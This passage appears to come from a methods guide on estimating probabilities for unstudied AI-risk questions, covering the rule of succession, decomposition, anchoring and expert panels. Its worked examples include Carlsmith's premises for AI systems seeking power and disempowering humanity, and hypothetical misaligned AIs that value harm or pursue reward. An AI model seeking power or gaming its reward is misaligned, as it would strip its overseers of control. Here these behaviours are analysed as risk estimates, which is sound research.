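If every long-run rate p between 0 and 1 is equally believable at the start, then after s successes and n − s failures, Bayes' theorem gives each rate a weight proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). The weighted average of p is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

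If researchers had examined 20 small misaligned models and found none that valued harm for its own sake, the rule would give 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next one. With so few trials, this estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption. The rule can't give a figure as low as 1 in 1,000 until researchers have examined 998 models without finding one that values harm this way.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. After n trials without an event, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + k + 1) that the next k trials will also pass without one. There was no nuclear war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so counting years as trials gives a probability of 1/82, or 1.2%, for the following year. Counting months also gives 1.2%. But somebody who applied the rule at the start of 1946, before there was any record, would have got 50% for the first year by counting years and 92% by counting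 months. The choice of unit therefore matters most when the record is short, as it usually is for unstudied questions.

Tom Davidson developed the idea further in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", which estimates when AI might match human abilities from little more than the history of attempts to build it. He mainly replaced the initial 50% with a first-trial probability, f, chosen by looking at loosely comparable cases. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1 / (n + 1/f), which reduces to Laplace's rule when f is 1/2. If the panel member takes f = 1/100 from her human reference class, 20 models without a success lower her estimate only slightly, to 1/120, or about 0.8%. The result now depends mainly on her choice of f, but she could at least give a reason for that choice.

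### Multiplying factors

Decomposition breaks a question into parts that are easier to estimate. For example, fiction and history describe many people who enjoy cruelty, so an AI could learn to value harm from its training text. The panel member gives a 0.3 chance that a misaligned AI absorbs its goals from text, and a 0.02 chance that valuing harm is among those goals if it does. The chance that a misaligned AI learns to value harm from text is then 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

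Suppose she thinks each factor could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, so that the first lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the second between 0.007 and 0.06. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. A factor of 3 is 0.477 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and independent errors combine there as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.477² + 0.477²) = 0.675, and 10^0.675 = 4.7.

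The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 4.7, so its range is roughly 0.1% to 3%. If each factor's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product's range also has a 90% chance of containing its true value.

The middle of her range for the share is 0.6%, but the range extends much further above that figure than below it. On the same assumptions, the average of the possible shares is about 0.9%, and this average should be her credence that a randomly chosen misaligned AI values harm for its own sake.

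The errors are independent only if learning that one factor was too high would tell her nothing about the other. That is doubtful here, because if she overestimates how strongly fiction shapes an AI's character, both numbers will be too high. When the two errors always go together, the product is uncertain by the full factor of 9, and the range becomes 0.07% to 5.4%. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that correlated errors can be "explosive", since two factors that are both 20% too high make the product 44% too high. The problem gets worse with more factors: six factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, give a product uncertain by a factor of 15 if the errors are independent and 729 if they always go together. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* likewise treats multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

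The calculation also assumes that an AI can come to value harm only by absorbing the goal from text. There is a 0.7 chance that it gets its goals in some other way, and it might still value harm then, for example because it trained in contests where its rivals' losses went along with its own rewards. If she gives that a 0.01 chance, the full calculation is

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.013, or 1.3%,

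which is more than double the first answer. Leaving out a route always makes the estimate too low, and the range of 0.1% to 3% made no allowance for it. Asking "and what if not?" at each step is a simple way to find missing routes.

She can also consider each piece of evidence separately, instead of each cause. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a language-model forecaster that calculates a base probability, then multiplies its odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. The panel member's odds from the human reference class are 1 to 99. Suppose tests have found no sign of cruelty in an AI. An AI that values harm might hide it, so suppose it would get this result half as often as an AI that doesn't. The odds fall to 1 to 198, or 0.5%. The method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given the true answer. An AI that can hide its cruelty in one test can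 probably hide it in a similar one, so a second clean result shouldn't halve the odds again.

| Route, all with invented inputs | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Comparison with two and three dice | 0.3% |
| People as a reference class | 1% |
| Rule of succession, none in 20 trials | 4.5% |
| The same rule with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
| Two factors, one route | 0.6% |
| Two routes | 1.3% |

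All but one of these estimates lie between 0.3% and 1.3%, and the exception comes from a rule that can't give a lower figure with 20 trials. She can reasonably settle on 1 in 100, the nearest rung. The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because one person chose all the inputs. If the estimates had differed by a factor of a hundred, she should have looked for the mistake. People tend to skip this step. In an earlier experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong cite, people who had two conflicting estimates of the same quantity generally settled on a number in between.

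### When decomposition improves estimates

Armstrong and colleagues tested decomposition on 151 students. Half answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half estimated the parts, including the population, the percentage who smoked and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco. Of the direct estimates for tobacco, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts.

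The researchers compared the two methods 13 times, using five questions and three groups of students. Decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine of these comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. It helped most on the questions the students knew least about, but their answers were still poor. In one group, the typical direct estimate of the number of postcards in the Philadelphia contest was wrong by a factor of 831, and the typical decomposed estimate by a factor of 148.

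Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong found a more limited benefit. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked about ten quantities. The table shows the typical factor by which each group was wrong, so 1 would be perfect.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
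| Car accidents a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

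Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. The researchers describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a median gain of about fourfold.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. People had to estimate the US population as one part, and their median estimate was wrong by a factor of two. The parts were no easier to estimate than the answer itself, and their errors didn't cancel. The method therefore needs a target that people find hard, parts that they find easier, and errors that aren't strongly correlated in the same direction. A panel can check whether the parts are easier by comparing how much its members disagree about them with how much they disagree about the whole.

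Other experiments give mixed results. *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that decomposition had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, while those who used decomposition tended to guess too high.

The experiment closest to the panel member's task is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), because it involved probabilities rather than large quantities. Business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating how likely the answer was if a related event was true and if it was false, as she did with her two routes. The second method produced more accurate probabilities, which were also more consistent when the students repeated the test. It seems to have helped by averaging out random errors and making overly extreme answers less common. On an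 unstudied question with a very low true probability, however, discouraging extreme answers could push an estimate too high.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that much of the published research is about forecasting time series, such as sales figures, which has little to do with multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. The article suggests a short experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, with or without decomposition, in under six hours. One reader commented that people who break up a question also think about it for longer, so extra effort could explain the gains. The 1975 results offer weak support for this, because decomposition helped less in the group whose members all had to use the full fifteen minutes. In that group, the typical direct estimate for tobacco was wrong by a factor of 9 and the decomposed one by 5.7. In the first group,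 which had no such instruction, the factors were 103 and 2.1. But the wording and order of the questions also differed between the groups.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used decomposition to estimate how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe. He divided the argument for this outcome into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

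| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
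| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the answer to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Moderate increases in several of the probabilities are enough to double the product. If he had raised each of the first five by 6 to 12 points, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the result would have been 10.4%.

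Carlsmith said that his numbers were unstable. When he put low and high guesses into all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The revised figure was consistent with the original one by the standard of an order-of-magnitude estimate. Readers learn more from the premises than from the product. Aschenbrenner, for instance, could say that he disagreed mainly about the fifth premise, whether people would be able to correct misbehaving systems, and the two could then argue about that.

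### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common criticism of estimates like Carlsmith's is that multiplying many steps can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5^6 is 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

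Part of the criticism is that people don't properly condition each stage on the earlier ones. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage was then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. Using 45% for every stage gives a 0.8% chance of passing all six. But a candidate who keeps winning is probably a strong one, so the correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.4^6, or 5.7%, about seven times higher. After four wins, his chance of passing the next stage would have risen to 77%. Even people who know that they should condition on earlier stages find it hard to imagine being that surprised and to change their minds enough.

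Critics also say that lists of stages leave out other ways to reach the outcome, as the panel member's first calculation did. Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never happened. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Somebody who never goes above 80% for any stage will give at most 26% to an outcome with six stages and 7% to one with twelve, so a determined sceptic can lower the estimate by adding stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made this criticism, concluded that people should avoid the method.

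Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) a ridiculous example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), replying that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and knew of no alternative route with even a 0.1% chance. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps coming true and to update fully on them. He also admitted that the many "other" categories in an early version together gave a 75% chance of failure.

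Kaufman defended the method itself by pointing to businesses, which often predict how many people will buy a product by estimating how many will complete each step towards buying it. In his view, this works much better than guessing the overall figure. But businesses can usually measure how many customers complete each step, while nobody can measure how often Carlsmith's third premise comes true, so their success is weak evidence that the method works for questions like his.

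Carlsmith raised the same worries about his own estimate. He agreed that catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite having little incentive to, so his product was a lower bound. But he noted that someone who guesses the conclusion's probability directly can overlook how many things have to go wrong. That is a good reason to keep the steps, but not to treat their product as the final answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for language models to use the steps more loosely. One model writes up to five sub-questions, and other forecasters answer them without knowing the main question, so they can't bias their answers towards a conclusion they like. The first model then uses those answers as additional information for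 its own forecast.

### Starting from the opposite conclusion

A good test for these biases is to argue for the opposite conclusion and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Carlsmith tried this in an appendix. He rewrote his premises as ways for things to go well, such as it not being possible to build the systems by 2070 (35%), and got about a 95% chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe. But he had subtracted each of his original credences from 100%, so the answers had to agree. He said he was too used to thinking in terms of his six premises for the exercise to reduce bias much.

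He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If splitting up the argument had lowered his estimate, merging the premises should have raised it. But he gave 20% to the last premise, which combines three of the original ones whose product was 25%. This is some evidence that splitting up the argument did not lower his estimate, though he already knew the original total.

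A stronger test is to make a new list of steps. Suppose someone argues that once people can build such systems, humanity will be safe only if researchers find a reliable way to give them the intended goals (70%), every leading developer uses it (60%), and it keeps working as the systems improve (70%). These invented numbers multiply to 29%, which leaves a 71% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's last five premises, which also assume that the systems can be built, imply an 8% chance of catastrophe. Both lists look reasonable, but they can't both be right. The list for safety also leaves out some routes to safety, since people might have little reason to build such systems, or might shut down the first ones that misbehave. Anyone who would have accepted either list now has to look for missing routes in both.

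The panel member can test her 1% in the same way. A misaligned AI could come to value harm for its own sake from text, contests with rivals, or something else. If she gives a 98% chance that it does not pick up the goal from each source, the product is 94%, which leaves 6% for AIs that value harm. Her reluctance to give very high numbers now pushes the estimate up. To choose between 1% and 6%, she can go back to the dice and ask, for each source, whether she would rather bet that the AI picks up the goal there or that two ten-sided dice both come up 1. If she prefers the dice every time, each source has a probability below 1%, the total is below 3%, and she should have written more than 99% instead of each 98%.

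## Anchoring and how to limit it

The panel member who settled on 1 in 100 started with dice, so she herself chose the first numbers she tested. If the organiser had instead handed her a form with "20%" filled in as an example, she might have written 5%, even though the example contained no information about AI. When a number that someone encounters before answering pulls their answer towards it, psychologists call the number an anchor and the effect anchoring.

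### Measuring the pull

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched it stop and said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members. They then estimated the actual percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

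Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the effect. Their anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' median answers, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, it is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. In their experiment, the researchers first asked a separate group to answer without any anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers as the low and high anchors. This let them compare questions about different quantities, because each anchor was equally extreme relative to what people would otherwise have said.

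The index also gives a rough way to undo the damage. If a is the index and b is what people would have said without an anchor, then

stated answer = (1 − a) × b + a × anchor.

If the two anchors influence answers equally strongly, both groups' answers to the wheel question fit a b, the estimate people would give without an anchor, of about 34%. Testing that assumption requires a third group that sees no anchor.

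### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they usually stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 45% if they started from 65%, and at 25% if they started from 10%. People can also create their own anchors. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, the median answer was 512. Students who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 had a larger result after the first few steps, and their median was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. If insufficient adjustment is the cause, people should do better if they keep adjusting past the first plausible value, or if they choose their own starting point before they see anyone else's.

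Another explanation is selective recall. If someone is asked whether the chance that Agent-3 will pursue reinforcement is above or below 80%, they may think first of the argument that training weeds out every other goal. If they are asked about 5% instead, they may think of how few people are obsessed with their own reward signals. Either way, they base their estimate on one-sided reasons. There is some evidence for this in how people take longer over their estimate after an absurd anchor than after a believable one, presumably because they could reject the absurd one without recalling anything about the subject. If this explanation is right, trying harder won't help much unless the person looks for reasons on the other side.

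An anchor might also change how people use a scale without changing their beliefs. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued for this in 2012, after finding that seeing a number on one scale, such as pounds, changed people's later answers on that scale but not their related judgments on other scales. If that is what happens, arguing for the opposite answer would do little, because the anchor wouldn't have distorted people's beliefs. It would be better to ask again without using that scale, for example by offering a choice between two gambles.

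These explanations can all be partly true, and nobody knows which matters most for an unstudied question, so it makes sense to combine remedies that work in different ways.

### Professionals and replications

Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported an experiment in which German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice before choosing a sentence. The dice were loaded to total 3 or 9, and participants treated the total as the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled 3 chose 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose 7.8. The index calculated from these averages is 0.42, slightly higher than for the wheel, and experienced participants were no less affected than others. The case was a written one with no real defendant, so the effect in court could be smaller.

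First-hand knowledge may not protect against anchoring. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that anchoring can be weaker. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters ended up much further apart than we would expect if other people's numbers had influenced them as strongly as the wheel influenced its audience. However, these forecasters had recorded their own estimates before the discussion began, which is a standard protection against anchoring.

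The basic effect has replicated well, unlike many famous results in psychology. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a larger effect than the original study did. The handbook chapter *Anchoring effect* says that 20 students answering four pairs of questions are enough for a reliable classroom demonstration. A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues found a moderate average effect on legal decisions, though it varied widely between studies.

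Anchoring has been strongest in experiments where people had to compare the anchor with the quantity they were estimating. Numbers that people just happen to see seem to have much less effect. In 2020, David Shanks and colleagues found little or no effect from such incidental numbers, despite earlier reports that people would expect to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. A question like "Is it above or below 20%?" is therefore a greater concern for organisers than the page number on the form.

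### How anchors get into an unstudied question

An anchor of 70 miles lowers people's estimates of the Mississippi's length, even though anyone who knows a little geography can reject that figure. An expert estimating the probability that Agent-3 has a particular goal has almost no facts that could rule out an anchor of 5% or 80%. The only published estimate may also come from a single researcher. If that estimate is 10%, everyone who takes up the question later is likely to see it first, with no measurement to compare it with.

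Instructions can easily introduce anchors. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained to respondents what it means for something to be 100%, 50% or 0% likely, and what it means to be above or below 50%. The explanation is clear and correct, but it gives a respondent who believes that something has a 1 in 10,000 chance no reference point between 50% and 0%. A slider that starts at 50% creates a similar problem, and one that moves in whole percentage points can't record 0.3%.

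Round numbers also shape answers. Kokotajlo and his two co-authors gave 24 credences in the AI Goals Forecast. All are multiples of 5%, six are exactly 50%, and none is below 5%. Rounding to a multiple of 5% hardly matters for a middling probability, but somebody who believes 1% has to report either zero or 5%, which is five times larger.

An earlier question in the same survey can also supply an anchor. If respondents estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe immediately before the chance of one particular kind, they can adjust downwards from their first answer. Organisers can randomise the order of the questions and check whether the answers differ with the order.

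A respected colleague's opinion is harder to classify because it is partly evidence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes the forecaster Linch, who thought one of his comments had arguably changed the estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by about 10%. If the comment contained a good argument, people were right to change their estimates. If they changed them because a well-known forecaster had named a figure, many of them were repeating one person's guess. Asking each person which argument changed their mind helps to tell these cases apart.

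### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found by far the largest shift of this kind when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' figures and the specialists'.

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. The form listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

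| Outcome by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Factor by which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At the end of the tournament, AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed by about a factor of eight, while changing the form moved the public's answer by a factor of 600,000. A shift that large would also reverse many decisions. With these probabilities, the two colleagues would fund their safeguard after reading the first form and drop it after reading the second.

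The test doesn't show what caused the shift, because the second form changed both the format and the examples. Separating their effects would take four groups, covering each format with and without examples. Readers of the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested giving the rare examples as percentages, so that death by lightning becomes 0.0003%, or keeping "1 in X" but using common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6).

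Two observations fit the idea that anchors change how people use a scale. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, says that the institute later removed the rarest examples and asked the public again, and that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" and used whatever number the form provided for that. Also, going by the medians, AI accounted for two-fifths of the total risk in the first form (2% out of 5%) and half of it in the second, so people's view of how the two risks compare changed far less than the numbers they gave.

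Both the 2% and the 1 in 30 million may reflect how the question was asked rather than what the public believes. People who see only percentages may have no good way to express a tiny risk. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%. But a list full of rare accidents may lead people to think a tiny number is expected.

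Known probabilities can be useful information as well as anchors. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that deadly stings are probably more common and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she knew something about how the two risks compare. Hardly anyone knows how lightning compares with extinction by AI, so on that question the same example gives forecasters a feel for small numbers but little reason to raise or lower their estimates. Karger says that nobody knows whether such examples improve forecasts on average.

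At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the two forms on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected both groups' answers to shift less, since most of the experts had thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller shift could still be large. A fall by a factor of only 1,000 would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI into about 1 in 260,000.

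### Getting answers before the anchor

The most dependable protection against anchoring is for each panel member to write down a number and a few sentences of reasons in private, before any discussion and before reading published estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had one model play a group of experts, and after these simulated experts had seen each other's answers, most of their disagreement was recorded only in the first-round answers. A private answer can also anchor its own author, who may be reluctant to abandon it later, but this is a smaller problem because the members' own anchors will at least differ from one another.

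Soares used a simple version in his essay on the long-run future. After defining the scenarios and outcomes, he invited readers to estimate the probabilities themselves, linked to a thread for posting them, and left blank space before his own numbers. The method is easy to use, but it works only if readers stop to write down their estimates. It also doesn't measure how much his numbers would have influenced them.

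Kokotajlo and his co-authors did the same for language models when they deleted their own guesses from the AI Goals Forecast before asking for the models' credences. Deleting the guesses was better than leaving them in with a warning, because a model that has already read a number has no obvious way to ignore it on request. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities (2025)* includes a prompt with such a request, that the model make sure its prediction "is not influenced by initial values or assumptions". The deletion removed only the most direct anchors. The document still contained the example of an AI that pursues reinforcement in 95% of circumstances, and two of the three models in the table gave reinforcement a higher credence than any of the authors did. Giving the models a copy without that example, in a fresh conversation, would show whether it affected their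 credences.

### Arguing, bracketing and asking twice

When people have already seen an anchor, the best-supported remedy is to ask them why it might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by bringing a ten-year-old car to German mechanics and dealers and asking what it was worth. The person with the car first suggested either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told some of the experts that a friend thought his figure was too high or too low, and asked them for arguments against it. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor estimates was considerably smaller among those experts than among the others, though it didn't disappear. Someone who has read that the chance of Agent-3 pursuing reinforcement is 50% should therefore write down the best reasons for 5% and for 95% before answering.

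Interviewers also often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that the expert doesn't settle on one number and then stay close to it. The evidence that this reduces anchoring is weaker. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments (2026)* compared direct questions with requests for several estimates in five experiments on language models, and found that asking for several estimates did not uniformly reduce bias. The extremes can also become anchors. An expert who names 0.1% and 20% may pick the ordinary midpoint, about 10%, when the geometric midpoint is 1.4%. Asking for the extremes is still worthwhile because people usually give ranges that are too narrow, but it can't replace a private first answer.

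Using more than one format at least reveals a problem. The AI Impacts surveys got different answers when they asked for the probability by a fixed year than when they asked for the year at a fixed probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first of these surveys, averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when the answers are fairly close, but not for the public's estimates of extinction by AI, which were 2% and 1 in 30 million. The ordinary average of those is 1% and the geometric average is about 1 in 39,000, so the result would depend on which average was used.

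It is better to show an expert both of their answers and ask them to choose. An interviewer might say, "You wrote 2%, which is 1 in 50, and later 1 in 30 million. Would you rather bet on this happening or on seven ten-sided dice all coming up 1?" The dice have a 1 in 10 million chance of all coming up 1, so an expert who prefers to bet on them must give up the 2%. If the expert prefers the other bet, they must give up the 1 in 30 million, and the interviewer can then remove dice one at a time until the expert finds the choice difficult.

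Organisers who can't remove an anchor can still measure its effect. Suppose they ask half of a large group whether a probability is above or below 1%, ask the other half whether it is above or below 20%, and then ask everyone for an estimate. If the medians are 3% and 9%, the index is 6/19, or 0.32, and the formula gives an unanchored estimate of about 4%. The same calculation in log-odds gives 5.5%. The correction is rough, since the two results differ, but readers learn that the choice of anchor alone could triple the answer.

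This test biases the answers of the people who take it, so a panel of 30 shouldn't use it on its main question. Random differences between two groups of 15 could also hide the effect. The organisers could try the test on members of the public, or on the panel with practice questions that have known answers. If a third group sees no anchor, they can check the formula directly.

### Publishing a number without anchoring others

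Publishing a quick estimate is useful because other people can object to it, but it also exposes every reader to an anchor. Suppose 30 researchers each privately believe that a risk is 1%, then answer a survey after reading a colleague's published guess of 10%. With an anchoring index of 0.36, each would write about 4%, or about 2% if the pull works in log-odds. The survey would then show 30 people agreeing on a figure that none of them believed beforehand. It would also seem to support the colleague's view that the risk is well above 1%, although the colleague's guess caused the result.

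Sealed answers limit anchoring while still letting people share rough numbers. Keeping all the numbers secret would also prevent anchoring, but it would bring back the vague words that hid the two colleagues' disagreement over the safeguard. With sealed answers, each person sends a number, their reasons and the date to someone outside the discussion before anyone publishes, and that person releases all the answers together. Readers then see several independent guesses at once and can compare them with later answers if people change their minds.

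People who don't know who else will work on a question can seal an answer without a go-between. They write the number and their reasons in a file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the file but impractical to reverse. When they release the file later, others can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a reader could compute the hashes for "1%", "2%" and so on until one matched.

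A person who has already published an estimate can no longer keep it private, but can still move it to the end of the article, after the definitions and arguments, and ask readers to write down their own answer before they reach it. Anyone who later surveys the field should ask respondents which estimates they had seen before they formed a view. If the median answer is 8% among those who had seen the 10% estimate and 2% among those who hadn't, the researcher should report both medians and explain that the difference could come from the anchor or from the kind of people who read such articles.

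## Running a panel of experts

After the members of a panel have privately recorded their first answers, they can read each other's answers, debate them, agree on a joint answer, or do nothing more and let a formula combine the answers. Each of the four best-known procedures uses a different one of these options.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Source of the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
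| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | The median or average of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | One discussion between two private rounds | The average of the second round |
| SHELF (the Sheffield framework) | A long discussion in a workshop | A distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | None | An average that gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions |

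Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) review the last three in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* and know of no experiment large enough to show which works best.

Suppose a panel has to estimate how often training like Agent-3's produces a reward-seeking system, meaning one whose main goal is reinforcement. The organisers could ask for the probability that Agent-3 turns out this way, or they could ask the experts to imagine 1,000 training runs that fit its description, each with its own tasks and Spec, and estimate the share that yield a reward-seeking system. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking about a frequency wherever the question allows it. A frequency has a true value, so an expert can give a range and be right or wrong about it. The runs have to differ in more than luck, because an expert who thinks the design settles the outcome would expect 1,000 identical runs to end the same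 way. If that expert thought that probably none but possibly all of the runs would yield a reward-seeking system, no single range could express that view.

### Why stated ranges are too narrow

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students about the industry and about the students' university, and each group was about as overconfident on its own subject as on the other's. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the true value but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the non-experts' ranges did.

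People also seem to have little feel for how wide a 90% range should be. In an exercise described in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. In 2007, David Budescu and Ning Du found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. We would expect this pattern if people picked a range that felt safe and paid little attention to the percentage requested.

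The four-step question asks the expert for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. Asking for the two ends separately helps a little by itself. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite the explanation that people then search their knowledge twice and find more varied evidence.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of the four-step question. Two asked 21 and 24 health experts about rates of infectious disease, and the third asked 34 ecologists and biologists about populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Earlier research found much more overconfidence, but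 with different people and different questions. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues made a fairer comparison in two of their own studies, testing the four-step question against one that named the confidence level in advance. The four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so it probably helps, but the benefit could be anything from tiny to large.

### Stretching a range to a common confidence

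When experts choose their own confidence levels, organisers can't compare their ranges directly. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 20% for the share of reward-seeking runs, with 60% confidence that the true share is between 5% and 50%, when the organisers want everyone's range to reflect 80% confidence.

The simplest method is to stretch the range in proportion. The original range extends 15 points below the best guess of 20% and 30 points above it. Multiplying both distances by 80/60 gives 20 and 40 points, so the new range is 0% to 60%.

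The same calculation also works in log-odds. In base 10, the best guess is −0.60 and the ends of the range are −1.28 and 0. The distances from the best guess to the ends, 0.68 and 0.60, become 0.90 and 0.80, so the new ends are −1.50 and 0.20, or about 3% and 61%.

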